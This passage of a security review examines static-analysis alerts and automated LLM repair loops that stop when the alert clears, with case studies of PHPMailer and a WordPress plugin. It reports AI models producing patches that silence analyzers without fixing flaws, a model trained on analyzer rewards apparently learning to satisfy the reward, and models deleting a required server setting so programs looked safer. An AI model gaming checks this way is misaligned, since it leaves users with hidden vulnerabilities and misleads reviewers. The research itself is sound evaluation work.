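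Analyzers differ more in what they miss when tested on a wider range of code. In *Testability Tarpits*, Al Kassar, Clerici and colleagues (2022) inserted language features one at a time into a tiny program with an obvious cross-site scripting flaw, and kept the features that made at least one analyzer miss the flaw. This gave them 122 patterns for PHP and 153 for JavaScript. Each of the six PHP analyzers handled fewer than half of the patterns, but together they handled about 66 percent. The five JavaScript analyzers together handled 85 percent. No tool handled every pattern that another did, so running a second tool could catch flaws that the first missed.

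These percentages apply to patterns chosen for being difficult, but the average PHP project contained 21 different ones. Al Kassar and colleagues also made the reverse of a silencing edit, automatically replacing five kinds of pattern with code that is easier to analyze. They changed 1,170 PHP applications this way and found 370 vulnerabilities in 43 of them.

Combining the alerts of several tools can also miss a flow if each tool loses the data at a different point. *WHIP* (Al Kassar, Compagna and Balzarotti, 2023) gives an example with two functions, where one analyzer loses the data in the first and the other loses it in the second. Neither finds a complete path, so neither reports anything, even though each could follow the data through the function where the other loses it.

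Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the sets of edges in the two analyzers' graphs. Running both tools finds a flow only if *E*₁ or *E*₂ by itself contains a whole path. In this example, only the union *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ does.

WHIP gives each analyzer access to some of the other's edges. It works on a temporary copy of the program and inserts artificial sinks around function calls to find where each tool still marks the data as tainted. If one tool follows taint from a function's argument to its result and the other loses it, WHIP adds an assignment that connects the argument directly to the result. It then scans again and repeats the process until it finds no more connections to add.

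Al Kassar and colleagues used WHIP with two commercial analyzers on 114 popular PHP applications. It produced 9,226 alerts that neither analyzer had raised alone. The researchers inspected 2,732 of these and confirmed 35 previously unknown vulnerabilities, so the method finds real flaws but requires a lot of manual review. Adding two open-source research tools made no difference, because they found no connection that the commercial ones had missed.

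Studies of C and C++ code show a similar pattern. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) cites results for 192 real vulnerabilities in C projects, where single analyzers missed 47 to 80 percent and combinations of analyzers missed 30 to 69 percent. The combinations also flagged 15 percentage points more functions, which would have needed review.

*A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) compared static analyzers with fuzzers, which run a program on many generated inputs and watch for failures. Of 112 known vulnerabilities, only static analyzers found 30, only fuzzers found 33, both found ten, and neither found 39. CodeQL found nearly all of the static analyzers' 40, so adding a second static analyzer to it would have helped little, whereas adding fuzzers raised the total from 40 to 73. The vulnerabilities were memory errors, which often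 crash a program and are therefore easier for a fuzzer to detect than an injected query that runs normally.

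## Automated repair that stops when the alert clears

A person who sees an alert disappear can ask why. Many automated repair systems have no step for that question. They combine an analyzer with a language model and run the two in a loop:

1. The analyzer reports an alert.
2. The system sends the alert and the surrounding code to the model, which proposes an edit.
3. The system applies the edit and scans the program again.
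4. If the alert is gone, the system stops and presents the patch. If not, it goes back to step 2, often telling the model that the last attempt failed.

The second scan is the loop's oracle, the means of deciding whether a fix is correct, and patch A could pass it.

### From grading fixes to selecting them

In the version of autofix that GitHub described in 2024, the model got one attempt per alert, and the developer decided what to do with the suggestion. The prompt contained the alert's message, the code along the flow and the help text for the check, usually with an example of a fix. The help text can suggest escaping, as CodeQL's page for SQL injection in C and C++ does. A model that copied the escaping call from that page's example but not the quotation marks around the value would write patch A.

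GitHub used the second scan to grade the system. It collected more than 1,400 JavaScript and TypeScript alerts from 63 checks, all in code that the projects' own tests covered, and applied each suggested fix. A fix succeeded if it met the four conditions described earlier, including a cleared alert and unchanged test results. GitHub then adjusted the prompt and the surrounding software until the success rate had tripled.

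People also reviewed samples occasionally, partly to check the accuracy of the automated verdicts. The 2024 post doesn't report how often the reviewers disagreed with a verdict, which would have directly estimated how many successful fixes were silencing patches. The collection has since grown to more than 2,300 alerts, and GitHub still applies the same four tests and spot-checks many of the successful fixes. It also warns users that a suggestion may remove only part of the vulnerability or none of it.

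In July 2026, GitHub made the second scan part of the repair. *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that explores the relevant files, writes a fix, reruns CodeQL and tries again if necessary. After two to four minutes, the agent opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that a developer has to review. In it, the agent explains why the fix closes the alert and lists the steps it took to validate the fix.

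A reviewer therefore learns less from a clean scan. When the model had one attempt, some suggestions left the alert in place, so the scan helped separate good suggestions from bad ones. If the agent keeps trying until the alert closes, nearly every patch that reaches the reviewer has a clean scan, including patches that only silence the analyzer.

The second scan won't report some alerts, whether or not the edit fixed them, because it omits the checks that raised them. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, the agent reruns a standard set of checks, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert that came from a team's own check or from the extended security set.

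Agents from other companies also receive analyzer feedback. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced in June that CodeQL now automatically scans code that agents such as Claude and OpenAI Codex write in GitHub repositories.

### Who checked the patches

In *DeepCode AI Fix*, researchers at the security company Snyk and several universities trained a model to repair code (Berabi, Gronskiy and colleagues, 2024). For training data, they needed pairs of programs, one with an alert and one with the flaw fixed. They point out that searching a project's history for changes that removed an alert, the obvious way to find such pairs, can also turn up changes that left the flaw in place. Such a change may only have made the faulty code unreachable or altered how the analyzer approximates the program.

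People with coding and security experience therefore labeled the changes. From 380,000 candidates, they produced more than 5,000 examples in which they agreed the change correctly fixed the problem.

Before the model sees a program, the system shortens it by removing code that isn't needed to trigger the alert. In one example, a web server saves an uploaded file under the name the user supplies, so a name containing directories can place the file elsewhere on the disk. The developer's fix strips the directories from the name. But deleting any single statement from the shortened program would also clear the alert, and would break the upload. Berabi and colleagues warn that careless data collection can yield models that "trivially satisfy bug removal metrics but actually learn incorrect fixes".

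Snyk's best model removed more than 80 percent of the reported defects (Pass@k) and exactly matched the developer's fix in 10 to 50 percent of cases (ExactMatch@k), where *k* is the number of attempts. Both measures are automatic. Pass@k is too generous because it counts patches that only silence the alert, while ExactMatch@k is too strict because a correct fix may be written differently from the developer's. The share of patches that really worked could lie anywhere in the wide range between the two figures. Neither figure is specific to injection fixes, since only 40 of the system's 156 checks concern security and the rest cover ordinary bugs.

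In *PredicateFix*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the analyzer's own rules to guide repair, aiming to help with alerts whose fix is too rare for a model to know. Their main example is a vulnerability in the database Apache Cassandra whose fix requires one particular configuration setting. A GitHub search found only 87 pieces of Java code that mention the setting. Without help, GPT-4o removed the existing configuration and broke the program.

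CodeQL's rule for this vulnerability contains the name of the setting, because a program that uses the setting is usually safe. PredicateFix searches for example code through such conditions, which programmers call predicates. A piece of code from a program without alerts is a useful example if some predicate in the rule meets three requirements:

1. The predicate is true of the example.
2. Reversing the predicate makes the alert in the vulnerable program disappear.
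3. Reversing the predicate makes a new alert of the same type appear in the program that contains the example.

Applied to injection, this method finds sanitizers that the analyzer recognizes. Suppose an analyzer's SQL injection rule has a predicate that matches calls to an escaping function and marks them as barriers to taint. Another program escapes a customer's name before a query, so the predicate matches that call. If PredicateFix reverses the predicate, everything except an escaping call becomes a barrier, and the alert in the shop's handler disappears. In the other program, an alert appears because the escaping call no longer stops the taint, so that call qualifies as an example.

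An example that meets the three requirements makes a difference to the analyzer, but it may not be adequate in the shop, where the query has no quotation marks around the id. A model might still copy the quotation marks, since it sees a few lines around the example. In the Cassandra case, the predicate checks only the name of the setting, so it would also accept an unsafe value.

The system first asks the model for a fix without any example. If the alert remains, it adds an example and asks again. It stops at the first patch that clears the alert, or after four examples from each part of its code collection have failed.

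Xiao and colleagues tested it with six models on 117 known vulnerabilities that CodeQL detects. They manually inspected the patches that cleared the alert and rejected those that removed or broke existing features.

| Model | Plain prompt: cleared | Plain prompt: correct | PredicateFix: cleared | PredicateFix: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 | 59 | 92 | 75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 49 | 84 | 66 |
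| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 47 | 88 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58 | 51 | 84 | 74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 56 | 91 | 81 |
| Qwen2 | 55 | 46 | 85 | 73 |
| Total | 357 | 308 | 524 | 445 |

PredicateFix produced many more correct patches than the plain prompt, though some of the gain may come from the extra attempts and not from the examples. Of the patches that cleared the alert, 14 percent were wrong with the plain prompt and 15 percent with PredicateFix. Because more patches cleared the alert with PredicateFix, the number of wrong ones rose from 49 to 79.

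The inspection checked for damage to the program. An inadequate sanitizer usually leaves ordinary features intact, so a patch like patch A could have counted as correct. Neither this study nor GitHub's accounts of autofix report how many injection fixes relied on an inadequate sanitizer.

Developers' own changes needed the same kind of inspection. When Xiao and colleagues assembled their test cases, they discarded 13 changes, one in ten of those that had passed the automatic test, because the alert had disappeared by accident. This happened, for instance, when a developer switched to a library function that CodeQL doesn't cover.

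### What a cleared alert is worth

The value of a clean scan depends on three quantities. Let *c* be the share of the model's edits that truly fix the vulnerability, *a* the chance that a true fix clears the alert, and *s* the chance that a wrong edit clears it. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a patch is a true fix when the alert has cleared:

> P(fixed given clear) = *ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*s*)

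With the invented values *c* = 0.3, *a* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.2, the model truly fixes 300 of 1,000 alerts. The alert clears for 285 of those fixes and for 140 of the 700 wrong edits. The scan is therefore clean in 425 cases, of which 285, or 67 percent, are true fixes. The other 140 programs, 14 percent of the original 1,000, are still vulnerable but no longer raise an alert.

The loop then tries again on the 575 alerts that remain. If each attempt is independent of the others and has the same three probabilities, the results develop as follows:

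| Attempts allowed | Fixed, no alert | Vulnerable, no alert | Alert remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 44.9% | 22.0% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 26.7% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 30.9% | 6.3% |
| No limit | 67.1% | 32.9% | 0% |

Retrying more than doubles the number of true fixes, but it also hides vulnerabilities that the analyzer had been reporting. After one attempt, a team knows about most of the programs that still need work, whereas with unlimited attempts, a third of the programs are vulnerable and the analyzer reports none of them.

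The loop can also discard good patches. If a model writes an adequate sanitizer that the analyzer doesn't recognize, the alert remains and the next attempt replaces the fix.

In the odds form of the same formula, a clean scan multiplies the odds that a patch is a true fix, initially *c* to 1 − *c*, by *a*/*s*. With the values above, the factor is 4.75, which is useful but modest evidence. If wrong edits clear the alert as often as true fixes do, the factor is 1 and a clean scan is no evidence of a true fix.

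With a better model, the same scan is much more reassuring. If *c* is 0.9 and the other values stay the same, 98 percent of the patches that clear the alert are true fixes. A high value of *c* is plausible for SQL injection. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns that Separate Human* (2026) reports an experiment in which models repairing insecure code did best on weaknesses with one standard remedy, such as the parameterized query used in patch B, where their success rate was often close to perfect.

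That experiment scored each repair with two regular expressions, one to check that the insecure pattern was gone and one to check that a secure pattern was present. The second check catches patches that remove the dangerous code without adding the protection. But a regular expression, like a list of sanitizers, matches a protection by its form, so the scores don't prove that every repair would withstand an attack.

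The table does not account for differences in difficulty between real alerts. Suppose the model fixes half of the alerts with probability 0.6 on each attempt and can never fix the other half. The average probability is still 0.3, and 67 percent of the patches that clear an alert on the first attempt are still true fixes. The easy alerts then disappear quickly, so the loop spends more of its attempts on the impossible ones. True fixes fall to 51 percent of the patches that clear an alert on the second attempt and 34 percent on the third. With no limit on attempts, 56 percent of all programs end up vulnerable without an alert. A reviewer should therefore trust a patch less if the system needed several attempts, and a repair system could easily include the number of attempts in its pull request.

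### Feedback about the alert can raise *s*

Independent attempts leave *s* unchanged because the model gets no feedback from a failed attempt. Most repair loops, however, give the model feedback that its last edit didn't clear the alert.

Suppose a model first tries to repair the shop's handler by writing a helper function that puts a backslash before each apostrophe. The analyzer doesn't recognize the helper as a sanitizer, so the alert remains. The model then replaces the helper with `real_escape_string`, and the alert clears. The feedback led the model from an unrecognized sanitizer to a recognized one, but neither stops `0 OR 1=1`, because the query uses the input as a bare number, without quotes.

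Feedback can also raise *c*, because a second report of the same flow may lead the model to bind the parameter to a placeholder. Whether feedback helps overall depends on which probability rises more. If *s* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 on later attempts, *c* has to rise from 0.3 to about 0.52 to keep the share of true fixes among clearing patches at 67 percent. If *c* stays at 0.3, two attempts leave 34 percent of the programs vulnerable without an alert, slightly more than unlimited independent attempts would.

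How far *s* rises when a model honestly tries to fix the flaw has to be measured. Cao and colleagues did not measure this, since their model had instructions to preserve the vulnerability. Better evidence comes from experiments that give a model analyzer feedback and then judge its programs by a standard other than the analyzer.

### Programs without alerts and programs without vulnerabilities

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on new code in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. In their main method, Steering, Semgrep scans the program after every line the model writes. When an alert appears, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommendation to the prompt, and lets the model continue. A variant called Comment puts the analyzer's message into the code as a comment. They also tested two versions of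 FDSP, an earlier method that repairs a finished program until the analyzer reports nothing. One version used Semgrep and the other used Bandit, a Python analyzer.

They applied these four methods to three models, for 12 comparisons with unguided code. The tasks came from RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python assignments that its developers chose because analyzers tend to flag the solutions. They used the analyzers to check each program for alerts and a separate language model to judge whether it contained an exploitable vulnerability.

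Guidance significantly raised the share of programs that worked and had no analyzer alerts in all 12 comparisons, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. It significantly raised the share that worked and were secure by the independent standard in only two comparisons. Both involved DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models, which gained 13.7 points with the Bandit version of FDSP and 11.9 with Steering.

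The study's small size doesn't explain most of this gap, even though small studies can miss real improvements. The share of working, secure programs fell in seven of the 12 comparisons, although none of the declines was significant. DeepSeek gained 11.0 points when it criticized and revised its own code without an analyzer.

Silencing was only one reason for the difference. Many alerts were false alarms. The independent judge considered 39 to 52 percent of the working programs with alerts to be secure, and clearing those alerts improved the analyzers' figures but couldn't improve security. Models also broke programs while trying to clear alerts. With the Semgrep version of FDSP, the smallest model's share of programs with Semgrep alerts fell from 74.0 to 1.4 percent, but 52 percent of the model's programs had no alerts and didn't work.

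For Steering, Lunghi and colleagues also recorded what happened after each kind of alert. On RiskyPy, 8.6 to 12.1 percent of these cases ended with a working program that no longer triggered the alert but was still insecure. These figures are upper bounds on silencing because the judge assessed the whole program, so a case still counted if the model fixed the flagged weakness but left an unrelated one.

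Their counts for the study's three benchmarks allow a rough estimate of P(fixed given clear). The next table includes only cases where the unguided program was insecure, the alert cleared and the program worked.

| Model | Secure afterward | Still insecure | Share secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 64 | 28 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1 | 9 | 10% |

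These shares are lower bounds for the same reason that the silencing figures are upper bounds, and many of the cases come from repeated runs of the same tasks. Even so, the shares differ greatly between models. With the same analyzer and rules, a cleared alert was decent evidence that DeepSeek had removed the vulnerability, but very weak evidence that the smallest model had.

The independent verdicts are uncertain. Two experts labeled 50 of the RiskyPy programs and agreed on only 66 percent of them. The judge agreed with one expert on 74 percent and with the other on 72 percent. Random errors in the verdicts make real security gains harder to detect, so the true number of improvements may be higher than two.

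Most of the rules were pattern rules, which flag a construct, such as Python's standard XML parser or a command that runs through the shell, whether or not untrusted data reaches it. Lunghi and colleagues didn't use CodeQL, which is too slow to run after every line. A taint analyzer that reports only complete flows might raise fewer false alarms and so produce a smaller gap. The percentages therefore can't serve as estimates of how often a repair loop for SQL injection ends with an inadequate sanitizer.

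Assignments in BaxBench, another of the benchmarks, required a web server to accept connections from outside its container, the isolated environment in which it ran. Semgrep flags the setting that allows this. The prompt told the models to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the assignment, but they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. This made the servers unreachable, so simulated attacks failed and the programs looked safer than they were.

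Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) found a cruder form of the same problem in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. They studied four techniques for making models write safer code, most of which earlier work had evaluated with CodeQL. For one model, they collected 183 cases in which a technique had replaced a working but insecure program with a broken one that scanned clean. In about 78 percent of these cases, the new program lacked the vulnerable code. One new program consisted of a few imports and the first line of an empty function.

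CodeQL also missed many of the vulnerabilities that remained. Dai and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found 21 vulnerable programs, of which CodeQL had flagged two. Such misses don't directly affect a repair that begins with an alert, since the analyzer has detected that flaw at least once. But they weaken the requirement that a fix raise no new alert, because a patch can introduce a flaw that the analyzer can't detect.

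### CodeQL feedback and attack feedback

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that is more favorable to analyzers. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini solve the 119 programming tasks in the CWEval benchmark and then revise its solutions over five rounds. They varied only the source of the feedback. The model could not see the benchmark's own tests, which check whether a program both works and resists attack, and the feedback was not based on them.

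One source was CodeQL. Another was FALCON, the researchers' own system, which runs attacks on the program and examines what happens. For the third, a language model read the code and gave a verdict. For the fourth, it wrote complete security tests with expected results.

| Feedback | Gain by its own measure | Gain on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
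| Model reads the code | 16.0 points | none |
| Model writes security tests | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With CodeQL, six more programs were free of alerts at the end than at the beginning, and eight more passed the hidden tests, so the model showed no sign of having learned to silence it. CodeQL was the only source with a larger gain on the hidden tests than by its own measure. The language model that read the code was far more misleading. It approved 19 more programs at the end than at the beginning, but the number that passed the hidden tests didn't change.

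CodeQL's feedback was weak because it seldom gave the model anything to fix. In a separate test on the same benchmark, CodeQL flagged 34 percent of the vulnerable cases and 18 percent of the secure ones. When it missed a program's flaw, the model got no useful feedback on that program in any round.

This may also explain why the result differs so much from that of Lunghi and colleagues. Their pattern rules flagged most of the RiskyPy programs, about half of them wrongly, so the models had many opportunities to change code only to clear an alert. CodeQL raised fewer alerts and so created fewer of these opportunities. The experiment is also too small, with gains of six and eight programs, to rule out occasional patches that only silence an alert.

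FALCON's advantage is large enough to be convincing, and it was measured with tests that an earlier research group wrote. But those tests also run attacks, which favors feedback from attacks over feedback from reading code. FALCON's own measure was too optimistic by about eight points.

### Training a model on the analyzer's verdict

A repair loop influences one patch at a time, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model by making high-reward outputs more likely. If the reward includes the absence of alerts, training favors whatever clears them, and any silencing technique the model discovers can carry over to later programs. Le and colleagues warn that rewards from static analysis can encourage superficial rewrites of this kind.

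They trained two small models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, on 655 tasks. Half of the reward came from ordinary tests of whether the program worked, and half came from a security measure that differed between training runs. The measures included the static analyzer from REAL, an earlier training method, and SecCodePRM, a model that others had trained to score the security of code. They then measured how many of the models' programs for 164 new tasks both worked and were secure, using tests that were not part of the reward.

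| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REAL (static analyzer) | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM (learned score) | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON (attacks) | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's reward rose during training. But the smaller model trained with the static-analysis reward eventually got worse at the new tasks while its reward kept rising, as one would expect if it was learning to satisfy the analyzer instead of writing secure code.

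Overfitting is another possible explanation, since the training went through the same 655 tasks 50 times. But the runs with FALCON's reward used the same tasks and settings and ended with much better results, so the choice of reward must have mattered. The scores can't show whether the weaker models wrote silencing code, broke more programs or learned less about security.

Adding the static analyzer to FALCON's reward improved the results by a further 8.0 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger one. Adding it to the learned score also improved the results, but only to about the level the analyzer reached alone. The analyzer's verdict evidently provided useful information that the attacks did not, and the models benefited from it when they could no longer earn the full security reward just by silencing an alert.

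## Fixes written by people

Developers were clearing alerts long before language models could write patches, and some tools that tracked their work used the same test as a repair loop. Coverity, a commercial analyzer from Synopsys, keeps a database of every alert it has raised in a project. If a developer marks an alert as a false positive or as intentional, Coverity lists it as "Dismissed". If Coverity no longer detects the alert in a new version of the code, it marks the alert as "Fixed".

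### Alerts that Coverity marked as fixed

Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams (2019), in *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?*, studied what that status meant in practice. They obtained the Coverity databases of five open-source projects that had used the analyzer for at least five years: the Linux kernel, the web browser Firefox, the file-sharing system Samba, the media player Kodi and Ovirt-engine, which manages virtual machines.

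Many alerts disappeared without any repair. In one scan of Linux, Coverity raised 18,016 alerts about parse errors, and all of them were gone in the next scan, on the same day. The researchers found four such batches and excluded from the study their 31,912 alerts, more than a third of the 89,125 collected. A faulty Coverity update caused one batch. Coverity also marked an alert as fixed whenever a developer renamed the file, then reported the same flaw as a new alert in the renamed file.

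After these and other exclusions, 39,495 alerts remained. For each alert that had disappeared, Imtiaz and colleagues checked whether developers had merged a change to the affected file between the last scan with the alert and the first scan without it. They counted the alert as fixed by a developer if such a change existed and neither deleted the file nor added a suppression comment.

| Project | Alerts that disappeared | With a matching code change | Share |
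|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 10,336 | 6,047 | 59% |
| Firefox | 9,522 | 6,193 | 65% |
| Samba | 3,055 | 1,148 | 38% |
| Kodi | 1,538 | 1,146 | 75% |
| Ovirt-engine | 1,302 | 905 | 70% |
| Total | 25,753 | 15,439 | 60% |

For the other 40 percent, the researchers found no code change that would justify the status. About 760 alerts had disappeared along with their files, and about 260 had disappeared because of suppression comments. The cause of some 9,500 others remained unknown. Developers may have changed Coverity's settings or edited a different file, or Synopsys may have updated the analyzer.

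The 60 percent isn't a success rate either. It leaves out real fixes in other files and includes unrelated edits that happened to touch the right file at the right time. The researchers also didn't check whether the edits worked. Patch A would have counted as a developer's fix, since it changes the file without deleting it or suppressing anything. Its size wouldn't have stood out, because the typical fix changed only two to seven lines of the affected file, depending on the project.

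In the databases, developers had recorded their own judgment on only 15 to 57 percent of each project's alerts, so most alerts had no human verdict to compare with Coverity's status.

The study can't show how often people silence injection alerts, because its most common alerts concerned problems such as resource leaks and the use of null pointers, where the analyzer usually has no sanitizer to trust. But it does show that a count of "fixed" alerts can be badly inflated even in projects whose developers follow the reports.

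### Alerts that developers suppress

Sometimes developers only want to silence the alert, not repair the code. In *Challenges with Responding to Static Analysis Tool Alerts*, Imtiaz, Rahman and colleagues (2019) analyzed 280 Stack Overflow questions about analyzers. The most common question was how to ignore or filter alerts, followed by whether an alert was a false positive.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, studied what happens to suppression comments after developers write them. They searched 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint, an analyzer for programming errors and coding style, and found 7,357 suppressions, or about one for every 900 lines of code. The study left out configuration files, which 26 of the projects also used to filter warnings, so the count understates how much developers had switched off.

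The researchers then examined ten of the projects in detail. Of the 1,873 suppressions in the newest versions, 952 (51 percent) no longer suppressed anything. In some cases a developer had fixed the problem and left the comment behind. In others, Pylint's developers had renamed the check, so the old comment no longer worked.

A suppression comment can start hiding warnings long after it was added, even if it hid none at first. Hu and colleagues traced the history of the suppressions and found 59 cases in which an existing comment began to hide additional warnings. Six of these comments had suppressed nothing until then. In one test file, a comment near the top initially hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down. Whoever wrote those lines probably never decided to suppress anything. In 36 of the 59 cases, the comment and the later code came from different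 people, and the two changes were 231 days apart on average. The annotation on the shop's `clean` function also came to hide warnings that it had not hidden at first.

The researchers also tried to find out why developers had suppressed 206 of the warnings in the Python projects, by checking the project's history or asking the developer. Developers had suppressed 63 of them (31 percent) as false positives. In 100 cases (49 percent), they accepted the warning as correct but chose not to act on it, usually because they preferred their own coding conventions.

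These reasons may not apply to injection alerts. Only 39 of the 7,357 suppressions concerned security, and ignoring a SQL injection alert is a much more consequential decision than ignoring Pylint's rules for naming functions. Suppressions of injection alerts still age the same way, because a comment has the same effect on later code whatever kind of warning it covers.

### How the wording of a report affects the repair

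When developers do try to repair the code, the analyzer's report is often their main source of information about the flaw. Mamede, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, tested whether a better report leads to better patches. They gave 25 people three C programs of about 100 lines each, all with at least one pointer to memory the program had already released. Most of the participants were graduate students, and 12 had never run or analyzed a vulnerability scan.

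Each participant saw three kinds of report, one per program. The first was CodeQL's own output, which names the problem and the line but doesn't suggest a repair. The second came from the researchers' system, SECGen, which passed CodeQL's finding to the language model GPT-4o. The model explained the flaw, described how an attacker might use it, and proposed a patch. The third came from Amazon Q, an AI-assisted analyzer that gave only generic advice.

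To evaluate the patches, the researchers ran unit tests, reviewed each patch by hand and checked it with ESBMC, a program that searches for memory safety violations. They did not judge patches by whether a scan came back clean. They called a patch correct if it removed the flaw and preserved the program's behavior, plausible if it removed the flaw but changed the behavior or a function's signature, and incorrect if the flaw remained.

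Nobody wrote a correct patch with Amazon Q's report, which is unsurprising because Amazon Q had identified the flaw in only one of the three programs. The comparison between CodeQL and SECGen is more informative because both reports were based on the same analysis. Participants who wrote a correct patch took about two thirds as long with SECGen's report as with CodeQL's. The odds of a faulty patch rather than a correct one were about five times as high with CodeQL's report as with SECGen's.

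In the paper's table, that last figure refers to incorrect patches, but in the text it refers to plausible ones. An incorrect patch leaves the program vulnerable, while a plausible one only breaks something else. The estimate is also imprecise, since the reported standard error is compatible with anything from no effect to a factor of about 27. Mamede and colleagues don't give the number of correct patches for each report, which would have helped to resolve both problems.

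SECGen's advantage may also come mostly from the suggested patches in its reports rather than from clearer writing. The patch was correct for two of the three programs, so participants could succeed on those by copying it. Testing reports with the same explanations but no patches would have separated the two effects.

The flaws in this experiment were memory errors, which have no equivalent of a recognized but inadequate sanitizer. Still, given the result, advice in an injection alert probably influences the repair. Advice to escape a value, for example, could lead a developer to write patch A.

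### PHPMailer's two patches

In December 2016, the developers of PHPMailer, a widely used PHP library for sending email, patched a command injection flaw by adding an escaping function. They had to release another patch four days later because the function was wrong for the context in which its output was used.

PHPMailer's *About the CVE 2016 10033 and CVE 2016 10045 vulnerabilities* describes both flaws. By default, the library passes each message to PHP's built-in `mail()` function, which runs the server's mail program through a command shell. PHPMailer included the sender's address as an argument to that program. On many websites the address came from a contact form, so a visitor could choose it. PHPMailer checked that it was a valid email address, but some valid addresses also have a special meaning in a shell command.

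The first patch applied `escapeshellarg`, the quoting function from the earlier `grep` example. According to SC Magazine's *Critical code execution flaw in PHPMailer took two patches to fix*, the developers released the patch on December 24 as version 5.2.18.

Used alone, the function would have kept the address in one piece. But `mail()` applies an escaping function of its own, `escapeshellcmd`, to what it receives. That function puts a backslash before special characters, including backslashes, and before any quotation mark that has no partner. An ordinary address with an apostrophe is enough to show the conflict:

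```text
address                 o'brien@example.com
after escapeshellarg    'o'\''brien@example.com'
after escapeshellcmd    'o'\\''brien@example.com\'
```

In the second line, the backslash makes the shell treat the next apostrophe as text, so the whole address is one safe argument. In the third line, the shell reads the two backslashes as one literal backslash, so the apostrophe after them opens a quoted string. The next apostrophe closes that string immediately, which leaves `brien@example.com` outside the quotation marks.

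This address only produces a misspelled sender, but if the exposed part contained a space, the shell would split it into several arguments. GitHub Advisory Database's *Remote code execution in PHPMailer* (2020) explains that attackers could use this to pass extra parameters to the mail program and then run their own code. It attributes the vulnerability to an incorrect fix for the earlier one.

Each function works correctly on its own, but applying one to the other's output causes the failure. A reviewer can catch a late `urldecode` by checking that escaping is the last operation on a value, but that check is harder here because the last operation happens inside PHP. A reviewer who read only PHPMailer's code would have seen the address go straight from `escapeshellarg` to `mail()`. PHP's documentation mentions the internal escaping, but the reviewer would have had to look it up and work out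 how the two functions interact.

The second patch, in version 5.2.20 of December 28, no longer uses the result of `escapeshellarg` and instead checks the address character by character, according to Solar Designer's (2016) summary on a security mailing list. It accepts letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, none of which either escaping function would alter. Solar Designer would have preferred to limit the letters to unaccented English ones, because the patch let the server's language settings determine what counts as a letter.

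The PHPMailer project warned that this protection might stop some complex but legitimate sender addresses from working, and advised anyone who needed them to send mail over a network connection, which doesn't involve a shell. The project regarded even the second patch as a workaround, and thought the proper repair would be for PHP to pass the arguments as a list or to stop starting the mail program through a shell.

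PHPMailer's account credits both discoveries to Dawid Golunski, a security researcher, and doesn't mention a taint analyzer, so the case is an example of an inadequate sanitizer but not of a silenced alert. But an analyzer that treated the arguments of `mail()` as a sink and `escapeshellarg` as a barrier for command injection would have flagged the original code and cleared the alert after the first patch.

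According to PHPMailer, both vulnerabilities also occurred in other popular PHP mail software, including Swiftmailer and Roundcube.

### A calendar plugin with two patches in two months

The Events Calendar, a WordPress plugin for event listings, went through a similar sequence in 2025, although the evidence about its cause is thinner. In September, Wordfence, a company that sells security software for WordPress, published *The Events Calendar <= 6.15.1* (2025), a record of a SQL injection flaw in versions up to 6.15.1. Any site visitor could exploit the flaw through the search parameter `s` and read data from the database.

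In November, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published another record, *CVE-2025-12197* (2025). It describes SQL injection through the same parameter in versions 6.15.1.1 to 6.15.9, a range that begins with the first version that was supposed to be safe. ZeroPath, another security company, states that the September fix was incomplete.

Neither record describes what the first patch changed. Both list the cause as "insufficient escaping" and a lack of "sufficient preparation" of the query, but Wordfence uses the same sentence for the plugin's other SQL injection flaws, so the wording isn't evidence of a particular mistake.

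The repair is a better clue. The Events Calendar's release note for version 6.15.10, the first version outside the affected range, lists improved validation of the `ORDER BY` clause. Escaping doesn't help there, as in the shop's sorted list of items. Most plausibly, the first patch protected the search term as a value but still let it influence the sorting, though this is an inference from one line in the release note.

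The plugin's other flaws are consistent with its developers fixing one route at a time, but they don't prove it. Wordfence's *The Events Calendar <= 6.6.4* (2024) describes SQL injection through a parameter called `order`. The developers responded with a version that "improves general escaping" for the plugin's database queries. In June 2026, Wordfence's *The Events Calendar 6.15.12-6.16.2* (2026) recorded another SQL injection flaw without naming the parameter. That makes four in less than two years, and the records don't show that they all passed through the same code.

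Wordfence credits individual researchers with the flaws it recorded, and none of the records mentions a taint analyzer. As with PHPMailer, the failures of these patches became public because somebody outside the project attacked the new version. Golunski found a way around PHPMailer's first patch within about two days. If an internal company application had the same faulty fix, an outsider might never attack it, and its dashboard would continue to list the flaw as "Fixed".

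### Comparing people with models

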